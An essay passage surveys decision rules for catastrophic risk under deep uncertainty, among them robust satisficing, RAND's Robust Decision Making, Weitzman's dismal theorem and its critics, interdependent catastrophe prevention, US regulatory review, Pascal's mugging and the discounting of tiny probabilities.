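*Robust satisficing* seems closer to what most people mean by robustness. "Satisficing" means looking for something good enough instead of the best. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose deciding what outcome would be good enough and then seeking the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

Suppose the group regards a policy as good enough if its expected loss compared with doing nothing never exceeds 10. The broad measure fails because it loses 92 at a probability of 0.1%. The narrow measure and doing nothing both pass, but the narrow measure is better at every probability in the range. Once the group discards any option that is worse than another throughout the range, only the narrow measure is left.

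However, this depends on comparing losses with the status quo. If "good enough" means a total expected loss below 500, the broad measure passes at every probability in the range, while the narrow one fails above 7.1%. The group could instead limit regret to 10. No option meets that standard across the whole range, so the group would have to ask which one meets it over more of the range. The narrow measure does so from 0.1% to 2.16%, and the broad measure from 1.76% to 10%.

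On an ordinary scale, the broad measure covers 83% of the range and the narrow measure 21%. But when probabilities differ by factors of ten, a logarithmic scale seems just as natural. On that scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 1% to 10%, and the narrow measure covers 67% of the range and the broad measure 38%. Which policy is favoured therefore depends on the scale, and the idea of robustness gives no reason to choose one scale over the other.

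In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a general version of this problem. To say that a policy does well under *more* of the probabilities, one needs a way to weigh them against one another. Such a weighting looks very much like a view about which probabilities are likely to be correct, and people turned to robust satisficing because they didn't think they could justify such a view.

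Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer. If the evidence is poor enough, the right attitude might be the whole set of probabilities, not treated as a list of candidates for one true figure. Measuring how much of the set supports a policy would then not be the same as assigning probabilities. They aren't sure this will persuade people, and they think the answer is much weaker when planners count possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen. In the running example, the answer would not help much even if correct, because the group would still have to pick a scale.

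They are more positive about satisficing itself, which they compare to *approval voting*, where people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. In this comparison, each probability corresponds to a voter. If voters can name only their favourite, similar options can split the vote. In one of their examples, 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two slightly different versions of the combined policy, each may get 30%, and the tax wins. Approval voting avoids this because most people who like one version will approve of the other.

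The protection works only if the standard for approval stays the same when somebody adds an option. So Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard over the limit on regret that planners in this field normally use. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If the Earth became uninhabitable, that would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it.

This argument is persuasive, but it makes the narrow measure harder to defend. A fixed limit of 500 on expected losses favours the broad measure, and a limit of 800 allows both measures but rules out doing nothing. Mogensen and Thorstad draw no firm conclusion about robust satisficing overall, partly because another voting method might be better than approval voting.

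### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a method called *Robust Decision Making* around 2000. It focuses less on choosing a rule than on finding out how plans fail. Planners build a computer model, list some candidate policies, and set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity. They run the model for hundreds or thousands of combinations of values from those ranges, each representing a possible future. Then they search the results for the conditions under which each policy does badly, revise the policies, and run the model again.

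For example, the first round might show that every proposed flood wall fails under a certain combination of conditions. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how planners could then try a new layout of walls, or change the set of futures to show the differences between the options more clearly.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an application from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as taxing carbon. Their model contained many energy users with different preferences, whose decisions affected the economy and each other. They compared a tax, a subsidy and both together. They knew some inputs quite precisely, such as the carbon dioxide concentration before industrialisation (280 parts per million). For others, such as how strongly energy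 costs affect economic growth, they had only a range.

There were too many combinations of inputs to try, so Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to find 1,611 that represented the rest reasonably well. They then identified the five inputs that mattered most for the decision, varied those, and judged each policy by its regret. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and either the new technologies became much more productive as their use grew or people could learn about them by adopting them.

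Robalino and Lempert also did a break-even analysis, with two probabilities instead of one, to find which values would favour each policy. The combination was better when climate change was at least moderately likely to do great damage and the economy was at least moderately likely to depart from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

A similar study of the narrow measure would vary its effectiveness and its cost as well as the probability of catastrophe. It would show that the measure does badly in the earlier cases where it prevents only 1% of the loss or has a side cost of 50. It would also show large regrets at high probabilities of catastrophe, so the planners might add a trigger for stronger measures if the danger becomes clearer.

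There is little evidence yet that Robust Decision Making leads to better long-term outcomes. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is too new for anyone to have observed its long-term effects, and that existing studies mostly look at how planners use the tools and what they think of them. Even without a track record, the method has the advantage of making people state the conditions under which their favourite policy would fail.

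### How much weight should the worst case get?

Voorhoeve (2021), in *Policy evaluation under severe uncertainty*, defends a moderate kind of caution, in which a planner considers more than the worst possibility. The planner averages an option's lowest and highest expected values, giving somewhat more weight to the lowest.

In his example, a health official has to choose a treatment for a disabling illness. A cured patient has a lifetime well-being of 80, and an uncured one has 30. An established treatment works half the time, so its expected value is 55. A new treatment works somewhere between 20% and 80% of the time, so its expected value is between 40 and 70. If the official puts 60% of the weight on the lower figure, the new treatment is worth 52. The official should then choose the established treatment, even if it has a small extra cost.

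Voorhoeve argues that this is permissible because rationality doesn't require people to invent precise probabilities that the evidence doesn't support. People who have only a range of expected values may reasonably give more weight to the lower ones. He also cites research in which many people avoided unknown odds when choosing for themselves and few preferred them, so a moderately cautious government would respect its citizens' attitudes. This implies that governments may spend more on protecting against a new pandemic than against an equivalent danger with known odds, such as traffic accidents.

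Voorhoeve acknowledges that this kind of caution is controversial because it conflicts with the *sure-thing principle*, under which a choice between two options should depend only on the states of the world in which their outcomes differ. He finds the principle attractive but thinks no theory can satisfy every attractive principle.

*Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (Rowe and Voorhoeve, 2018) starts from a real decision of this kind. In 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 influenza became a pandemic, the British government could either spend £1.2 billion on measures that included enough antivirals and vaccine for the whole population, or spend much less and keep a limited supply. The £1.2 billion was about 1% of that year's health budget.

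In the running example, moderate caution favours the broad measure. Putting 60% of the weight on the worst case is equivalent to acting on a single probability of about 6%, and gives an expected loss of 425 for the narrow measure and 221 for the broad one. A planner would prefer the narrow measure only if they put less than 19% of the weight on the worst case, which would be very optimistic. If the highest accepted estimate were 3%, the same 60% weight would be equivalent to a probability of about 1.8% and would favour the narrow measure, although maximin would still favour the broad one.

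### Does uncertainty call for less action or more?

People can be unsure both how likely the catastrophe is and how well a policy will work. A classic result in economics, from William Brainard's 1967 paper on how governments should steer the economy, suggests that they should do less when they are unsure of a policy's effect.

Suppose a planner wants to close a gap of size G, such as the difference between actual and desired employment. Each unit of policy closes k of the gap, so a policy of strength x leaves a remainder of G − kx. The planner chooses x to minimise the average square of this remainder, so large misses matter much more than small ones, and overshooting is as bad as undershooting by the same amount.

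If k were known to equal its average m, the planner would set x = G ÷ m and close the gap exactly. But suppose k varies around m with a standard deviation of s. The average squared miss is then

(G − mx)² + s²x²

The first term is the miss the planner expects. The second is the extra error that comes from not knowing k, and it grows with the strength of the policy. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

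x = mG ÷ (m² + s²)

This is G ÷ m multiplied by m² ÷ (m² + s²), which makes it smaller than G ÷ m. If G is 10 and k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, then m is 1 and s is 0.5, so the best policy has a strength of 8 instead of 10. The average squared miss falls from 25 to 20. Economists call the reduction in strength *attenuation*.

Attenuation, which seems to support starting with a modest measure, depends on assumptions that often fail for catastrophes. In Brainard's model, doing nothing adds no uncertainty, and doing too much is as bad as doing too little. The running example doesn't produce attenuation because it counts expected losses rather than expected squared losses. So if the measure's effectiveness is unrelated to the probability of catastrophe, only its average effectiveness matters.

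Brainard also recognised that the result changes if a policy's effectiveness depends on the size of the problem. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 5 or 15. If each unit of policy closes 0.5 of the gap when it is small and 1.5 when it is large, the best strength goes back up to 10. If the two rates are swapped, the best strength falls to 6. A good narrow measure resembles the first case because it has most of its effect when the danger is real, and this weakens the case for holding back.

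*Robust control*, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics from engineering, can recommend even stronger action. A policymaker starts with a model they think is roughly right but worries that it's wrong in ways they can't specify. They imagine an opponent who alters the model to do as much damage as possible, within a limit on how far it can depart from the original, and choose the policy that does best against this opponent. This is a form of maximin in which the accepted set contains models close to the policymaker's best guess.

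Marc Giannoni applied a similar worst-case approach to monetary policy in his 2002 paper *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* He studied a central bank unsure about the parameters of its economic model. The robust rule generally made interest rates respond more strongly to changes in inflation and output than they would have without the uncertainty.

For example, a planner faces a gap of 12, and each unit of policy reliably closes one unit. Whatever gap remains this year will be multiplied by some factor next year. The planner wants to minimise the sum of three squares: the strength of the policy, the gap left this year, and the gap next year. If the factor is certain to be 1, the best strength is 8. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average is still 1, but the best strength rises to 9, because a doubled gap adds four times as much to the sum. A planner who prepares for the worst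 case, in which the gap doubles, chooses 10. The uncertainty here is about what happens to the gap the planner leaves, so it is a reason to leave a smaller one.

But worst-case thinking doesn't always lead to stronger action, as Gadi Barlevy argued in his 2011 survey, *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*. The result depends on what the policymaker is unsure about. In Brainard's example, with k at either 0.5 or 1.5, a planner who minimises the largest possible miss chooses a strength of 10, so the attenuation disappears. If k could instead be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5, the policy might make the gap bigger, and the same planner would do nothing. Brainard's formula, with both extremes equally likely, would still recommend a strength of about 3.

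Someone deciding how far to go in guarding against a catastrophe should therefore ask where the worst surprise is likely to come from. If the danger could grow quickly while people wait, uncertainty about its growth is a reason to go beyond the narrow measure. If the broad measure could itself make the catastrophe more likely, a planner who guards against the worst case has a reason to hold back from it.

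## What does it cost to ignore the tail?

The decision rules above all take the catastrophe into account, but analysts often leave it out because they choose the best policy for the most likely outcome. In the running example, if the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the most likely outcome is that nothing happens and the narrow measure wastes its cost of 2. An analyst who considers only this outcome will reject the measure and give up an expected gain of 28. The same analyst would reject it at any probability below 50%, even though it breaks even at 0.067%, so this method requires a probability about 750 times higher than it should.

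The mistake is harder to notice when a danger can vary in severity. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman guessed that if governments tightened climate policy only gradually, the world would have a 5% chance of warming by more than 10°C within about two centuries, and a 1% chance of warming by more than 20°C. To see the effect of such a tail, suppose there is a 95% chance of 3°C of warming, a 4% chance of 10°C, and a 1% chance of 20°C.

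| How damage grows | Damage in the likeliest case (3°C) | Damage at the average warming (3.45°C) | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square of warming | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| With the cube of warming | 27 | 41 | 146 |

If damage grows with the cube of warming, the two unlikely outcomes account for more than 80% of the expected damage, and an analyst who looks only at 3°C misses nearly all of it. Using the average warming instead helps only a little.

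Weitzman called his probabilities "wildly uncertain", and they now look too high. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) cites a newer estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by two to five degrees. That leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees, and how bad that 5% is depends on the shape of the tail. A normal distribution would leave little chance of more than about six degrees, but one with a fatter tail could leave more than a 1% chance of exceeding ten.

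A policy that is best for the expected future can also fail badly in the tail. In a master's thesis, *Redefining Integrated Assessment Models*, Lingeswaran (2019) tested the climate policy that the economist William Nordhaus had calculated to be optimal in 30,000 simulated futures. It failed in 328 of them, about 1%. All the failures came from runs that used a fat-tailed distribution for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. The outcomes were disastrous only if damage also rose steeply at high temperatures, as Weitzman thought it would.

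### The dismal theorem

A probability distribution has a *fat tail* if outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme. Human height has a thin tail. Phillips-Robins notes that 95% of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3, and nobody is over nine feet tall. Changes in share prices have a fat tail. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500, an index of American shares, was about 50%, and the largest fall was about 26%. If monthly changes had followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the largest rise and fall would each have been around 15%.

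Weitzman's *dismal theorem* shows how a fat tail can come from ordinary ignorance, and how that tail then affects a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose consumption is 1 today and e^y in the future, where y is growth minus damage from climate change and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If people knew s, they could treat the chance of an extremely bad y as negligible, because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks very fast.

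But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, which in Weitzman's model stand for scientific and economic studies. The true s could be somewhat or much larger than the best estimate. Averaging over the possible values produces a different distribution, known as Student's t, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre. With about ten observations, an outcome five standard deviations below the average is roughly 900 times as likely as under the normal distribution, and with thirty, about 40 times. More data makes the tail thinner, but with any finite amount the ratio still grows without limit as outcomes get more extreme. Disasters are rare, so most data comes from the middle of the distribution.

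The theorem also needs an assumption about welfare. Economists commonly assume *constant relative risk aversion*, under which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to someone who already consumes C. If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable to them. Weitzman asks how much consumption people should give up today for one certain extra unit in the future. The answer is

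E[M] = β × ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of y and β is a discount for time. As y gets worse, the value of the extra unit grows exponentially. Under a normal distribution the probability shrinks even faster, so the total is finite. Under Student's t it shrinks only as a power of y, so the total is infinite.

The infinity comes from very low levels of consumption. If η is 2 and the density falls with the tenth power of y, the product of value and density starts to rise only when consumption is below about 0.7% of today's level, and people would be dead long before it fell that far.

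Weitzman avoided a literal infinity by putting a floor under consumption. He linked the floor to how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction, much as economists infer the value of a life from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If η is 2 and society values its survival at 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If it values survival at 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. His theorem is that, however much data people have, E[M] grows without limit as the value they place on survival grows. An analyst can always get a finite answer by choosing a floor, but the answer may depend mostly on that choice.

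### What survives the objections?

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He attributed much of the problem to the utility function. Constant relative risk aversion with η above 1 makes zero consumption infinitely bad, which implies that people would give up almost everything to avoid the tiniest chance of it, yet people accept small risks of death when they cross roads and take flights.

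Robert Pindyck made a related objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). He thought it made little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit, and showed that if this value has an upper bound, E[M] is finite even with a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify *more* spending than a fat-tailed one, because beyond a certain point worse outcomes add little to the total, and the probability of moderately terrible outcomes can matter more.

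Other economists objected that the theorem leaves out people's ability to respond. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, describe a paper by Millner in which the theorem fails once the model includes emission cuts, and one by Horowitz and Lange in which changes in saving and investment keep the economy from collapsing. Hwang, Tol and Hofkes (2016), in *Fat-tailed risk about climate change and climate policy*, found that controlling emissions can keep the best carbon tax finite, at least under conditions such as limited warming or low risk aversion.

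These objections show that the theorem doesn't imply we should spend without limit. An infinite expected loss is also a poor guide to action. If every available policy leaves a fat tail, every policy has an infinite expected loss, and we can't use expected loss to choose between them.

I think Weitzman's warning about cutting off the tail still holds. With a finite bound, the result is sensitive to where the analyst sets it, and Pindyck's own argument also depends on the bound. An analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes should therefore check whether including them would change the recommendation. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to their particular form.

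### A carbon tax can be too high

Anthoff and Tol (2010), in *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk*, tried to estimate how much spending the tail justifies, if not an unlimited amount. They used FUND, a 16-region computer model of the climate and economy with almost 900 uncertain parameters. They drew random values for all the parameters 10,000 times, and for each draw they calculated the world's welfare under carbon taxes from $0 to $500 per tonne of carbon. Some combinations of ordinary values turned out to be catastrophic, even though they had not put a catastrophe into the model. Average welfare was still drifting after 9,000 draws, as one would expect if the tail is so fat that no true average exists.

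The tax with the highest expected welfare in the 10,000 draws was $120 per tonne of carbon in 2010, or about $33 per tonne of carbon dioxide, rising over time. Average welfare may not mean much when the tail is fat, so Anthoff and Tol also used a version of minimax regret. The largest regret in a finite set of draws depends partly on chance, so they minimised a high percentile of regret instead. The best tax was then between $100 and $170, depending on the percentile.

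So taking the tail seriously changed the recommended tax only a little, and didn't make it unlimited. A modest tax removed much of the bad tail, but a $500 tax made it thicker again, because reducing emissions that fast badly slowed economic growth. Still, setting the tax too low did more harm than setting it too high by the same amount. Anthoff and Tol warn that these results come from one model without learning or geoengineering. Two other ways of measuring the danger in the tail widened their range of recommended taxes to between $20 and $330.

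Anthoff and Tol's later paper tested whether the tail is fat. It used three models that the Obama administration had relied on to estimate the *social cost of carbon*, the harm done by emitting one more tonne. They estimated a *tail index* for each model from 100,000 runs. An index below 1 means that no finite average exists. DICE and PAGE had indices well above 2, so their averages were finite. FUND's index was below 1 when they gave the distant future a lot of weight, and mostly above 1 when they discounted the future more heavily. Using 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers, they could not reject the dismal theorem.

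The PAGE results are weaker evidence against Weitzman than they look. PAGE draws its uncertain parameters from ranges with fixed limits, so its modellers had already ruled out the extreme values that might have produced a fat tail.

### Catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

Governments face more than one possible catastrophe. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that preventing all of them can be a mistake even if preventing each one, considered alone, is worth the cost.

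In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, consumption is 1 today and two catastrophes are certain to strike later. Each will halve consumption, so if nobody acts it will fall to 0.25. Society can prevent either catastrophe by giving up 35% of its consumption both now and later. They set η at 2, ignore discounting, and measure welfare as −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later), so numbers closer to zero are better.

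| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent either one of two catastrophes, so a project that prevents one for 35% passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But society would pay only 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because paying for the first project leaves people poorer, and giving up another 35% hurts them more. The second project is then worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than it costs.

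The second catastrophe also makes preventing the first more worthwhile. If only one catastrophe were coming, society would pay at most 33% to stop it, so the project, which costs 35%, would fail the test. With another catastrophe on the way, people expect to be poorer later, so they have more reason to protect what they will have.

Starting with the most valuable project and working down the list doesn't solve the problem. Martin and Pindyck convert each project's benefit and cost into units of welfare, B and K, and show that society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

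(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)

In one example, the first project has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. The first project scores highest on its own, at 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33. Doing all three scores 1.37. But doing only the two smaller projects scores 2.2 ÷ 1.5625, or 1.41, the highest of any combination.

Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven real dangers, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and a climate catastrophe. With η at 2, society should prevent all of them except the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With η at 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They stress that several inputs are speculative, so the results are better evidence that the choices depend on each other than that society should not prevent any particular danger.

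This gives cheap measures an advantage that a simple break-even calculation leaves out. A measure that costs a tiny share of consumption hardly makes people poorer, so a government can judge it more or less separately from other measures. But the costs of many such measures add up. Suppose there are many separate dangers, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. With η at 2, society should prevent only 17 of them, and with η at 4, only six.

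### How much do societies neglect?

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with presidential election results, county by county, from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra also compared later damage in counties that had received different amounts of money for preparation, and estimated that each dollar saved about $15 in future damage.

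This estimate assumes that, after statistical adjustments, the counties that received more money would have suffered similar damage to the rest without it. The estimate is also an average, so the next dollar might save less. It covers storms, floods and other fairly familiar disasters, and there is no comparable record for a catastrophe that has never happened. But the political incentive seems likely to be at least as bad for such catastrophes, since voters can't see one that a policy prevented.

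Robert Barro's *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (2009) estimates that society would willingly give up about 20% of GDP every year to eliminate economic disasters, but only about 1.5% to eliminate ordinary booms and recessions. Barro defined a disaster as a fall in output of at least 15% and used the twentieth-century record of 35 countries, where most disasters came from the world wars and the Great Depression. A disaster began in about 1.7% of country-years, and the average fall was 29%.

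Barro's main assumption is that people are quite averse to risk. He chose the degree of aversion so that his model would explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. If shares have earned more for some other reason, the 20% could be much too high. The figure is also the value of abolishing war and depression, which no policy on offer would do.

Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over twenty years, removing it would be worth over 5% of GDP a year. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to deal with Covid-19, which he treats as a mortality risk of about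 0.3%.

He also built a model that allows for uncertainty about the risk and about how well spending reduces it. In most of the cases he considered, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even when he gave no weight to future generations. This result depends crucially on the assumption that spending can substantially reduce the risk. If the best available programme cut a 1% risk by only a tenth, the simple calculation would support spending about 0.5% of GDP a year, and if nobody knew how to reduce the risk, it would support no spending.

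### What US agencies leave out

When Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022, no US agency had published a regulatory cost-benefit assessment estimating the value of mitigating pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating dangerous AI. Some of the climate models the government used left out extreme outcomes. Some agencies ignored risks below an arbitrary probability threshold.

Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, thinks procedure is a bigger problem than the methods. Agencies decide which rules to propose, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that Sunstein once ran, then reviews their analysis. This review can stop an agency from doing something foolish. But an agency that does nothing about a catastrophe gives the office no proposal to review, so nobody has to calculate the cost of doing nothing.

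The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, published both proposals. Livermore wants the White House office to search across the government for dangers, invite public comments, and identify measures whose benefits exceed their costs. There are precedents for this. Under George W. Bush, the office sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to take up worthwhile rules, and under Barack Obama it had them review their existing ones. Livermore says the office is already overstretched and would need more money.

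Phillips-Robins would have each relevant agency send the White House an annual plan with expert estimates of catastrophic risks and proposals for reducing them. He would also amend Circular A-4, the government's guidance on regulatory analysis, to make agencies consider fat tails. Agencies would still do a quantitative cost-benefit analysis, but if the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, they would also have to make a convincing case in words. If Livermore is right about procedure, the annual plans would probably do more good than the amendment, because better guidance on analysing rules doesn't help if nobody proposes them.

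The guidance has since returned to the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which normally discounts future benefits at 3% and 7% a year, where the 2023 version used 2%. Preventing a $1 trillion loss fifty years from now is worth $372 billion today at 2%, $228 billion at 3%, and $34 billion at 7%. Agencies therefore have less reason to count unlikely catastrophes, but they still can. The 2003 version lets them add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations, and it calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more.

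### Spending too much after a disaster

Spending too much on unlikely catastrophes can also be a mistake. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States greatly increased its spending on domestic security. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart put the increase at about $75 billion a year and asked how many attacks it would have to counter to be worth the money. They assumed that the extra spending reduced losses from terrorism by 45%, which they considered generous.

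One of their examples was an attack like the failed 2010 car bombing of Times Square, with a loss of $100 million if it had succeeded. The spending would break even only if there would otherwise be 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. The calculation is the same as for the narrow measure, but with a number of attacks in place of a probability.

The politics may resemble what Healy and Malhotra found. If voters reward a visible response to the last disaster, governments can spend too much on that kind of disaster and neglect others that have not happened yet.

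However, Mueller and Stewart's figure depends heavily on the size of the attack. On the same assumptions, attacks costing $200 billion each, roughly the scale of September 11, would justify the spending if one would otherwise happen every 14 months. A 3.3% annual chance of a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion would also justify it. Martin and Pindyck roughly estimate the chance of nuclear terrorism at about 4% a year, so someone who accepted their estimate could defend the whole $75 billion. But they would also have to believe that the money reduced the nuclear risk by 45%, and screening airline passengers does very little to stop a bomb in a shipping container.

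## Can a tiny probability justify anything?

The extra $75 billion a year that the United States spent on domestic security would pay for itself if the annual chance of a $5 trillion attack were at least 3.3%. Anyone who wants to defend the spending at a lower probability can imagine a worse attack. If the attack would cost a thousand times as much, an annual chance of 1 in 30,000 would justify the same spending.

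The same argument works for any policy, because the break-even probability shrinks towards zero as the imagined loss grows. In the running example, the narrow measure breaks even at a probability of 1 in 1,500 when the loss is 10,000 units, but at only 1 in 1.5 billion when the loss is 10 billion. Even a ruinously expensive measure passes if the disaster is large enough. The strongest form of the objection is that expected value can't reject any precaution if somebody can describe a terrible enough disaster and nobody can prove it impossible. Policy would then depend on who could imagine the worst disaster, and it would no longer matter whether a measure was narrow.

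Even with a limit on the loss, very small probabilities can justify large spending. Suppose we count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $10 million, roughly as US agencies do. A $1 billion measure that was certain to prevent human extinction would then be worth buying if the chance of extinction was above 1 in 80 million. Counting future generations makes that threshold much lower.

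### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky gave the objection its best-known form in a 2007 post on the forum LessWrong. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill a number of people so large that nobody could ever write out its digits. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But the expected number of deaths is the number threatened multiplied by the probability that the threat is real, and even a probability of 1 in 10^50 leaves a vast total. If the person being threatened settles on a lower probability, the stranger can name a bigger number. The problem is called *Pascal's mugging* after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is a good enough reason to believe in God.

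Other readers of the post had suggested giving a low probability to any situation in which very many people get hurt. In a comment at the time, which Wikipedia quotes in *Pascal's mugging*, Hanson proposed instead that such situations have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. If the chance that a stranger really controls the fate of N people is at most 1 in N, the expected number of deaths is never more than one, however large a number the mugger names.

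This is a promising answer because it still lets us take ordinary dangers seriously. The director of a laboratory that stores smallpox has power over millions of lives, and the virus in the freezer is good evidence of it. But the penalty may be too large in the most extreme cases. If N is large enough, no miracle the stranger could perform would persuade the victim, even if the threat were true.

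### Reckless or timid

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every decision rule has an unwelcome consequence. In the paper's story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the prize by ten and make it only 0.1% less likely. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket worth 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

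A theory that recommends every swap, and so ranks the last ticket above the first, is *reckless*. It recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A theory that rejects some swap is *timid*, meaning that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a very slight fall in its probability. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone whose preferences break this rule can end up trading in a circle.

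The paradox also works with losses. Losing a million lives for certain seems better than a 99.9% chance of losing ten million, which seems better than a 99.8% chance of losing a hundred million. Enough such steps imply that a government should accept the certain loss of a million lives to avoid a negligible chance of something unimaginably worse. Philosophers also call this conclusion *fanaticism*. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, asks whether we should make significant sacrifices to slightly lower the chance of an extremely bad outcome, and fanaticism implies that we should.

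The most natural way to be timid is to put a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up. A limit also leads to odd gambles. If ten billion deaths are almost as bad as anything could be, a 50% chance of a hundred billion deaths is better than ten billion for certain. A planner who adopted the limit to resist muggers would therefore take more risks with the largest disasters.

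Timid theories can also make distant events matter too much. If value has an upper limit, and many wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world may already be close to the limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add only trivial value, which Beckstead and Thomas find impossible to believe.

Another of their arguments concerns a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on and would then save 1,000 lives. An engineer redesigns it to save 10,000, but 1% of the time it partly fails and saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails, and so on. After a thousand improvements, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives when it works and none when it fails. A timid theory can imply that this machine is no better than the original, although every change made it better.

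### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, accepts a form of timidity by treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. One of his reasons is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A person who maximises expected value should therefore pay any price to play, and will very probably lose nearly everything. Monton argues that we shouldn't follow a rule that needlessly leaves people poor and close to death.

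A rule of ignoring tiny probabilities needs a threshold, and *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists several proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. Buffon's threshold is more than a hundred billion times higher than Monton's, so the rule can mean very different policies.

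Small chances also add up. A man who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day is ignoring a chance of about 3.6% a year. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seat belts, which hardly matter on any one trip but reduce a risk of death that comes to about 1 in 100 over a lifetime. If a lifetime contains 50,000 trips, the risk on each is about 1 in 5 million. Under Buffon's rule, a driver who considers only today's trip can skip the seat belt, but one who considers a lifetime of driving should wear it.

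Governments face the same difficulty when many people have to act together. Suppose a measure has a 1 in 3,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, but only if 10,000 towns each do a small part of the work. Each town's contribution has about a 1 in 30 million chance of changing the outcome. If every town rounds that down to zero, none acts. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues that people who discount small probabilities still can't dismiss the risk of human extinction.

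The simple rule also fails when every outcome is unlikely. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each payment is so improbable that the rule ignores all of them. Beckstead and Thomas suggest what they call *tail discounting*, which ignores the best and worst ends of the distribution, each with a fixed small probability, except to break ties. This handles Pruss's game well, but in catastrophe policy it sets aside the outcomes that the policy is meant to prevent.

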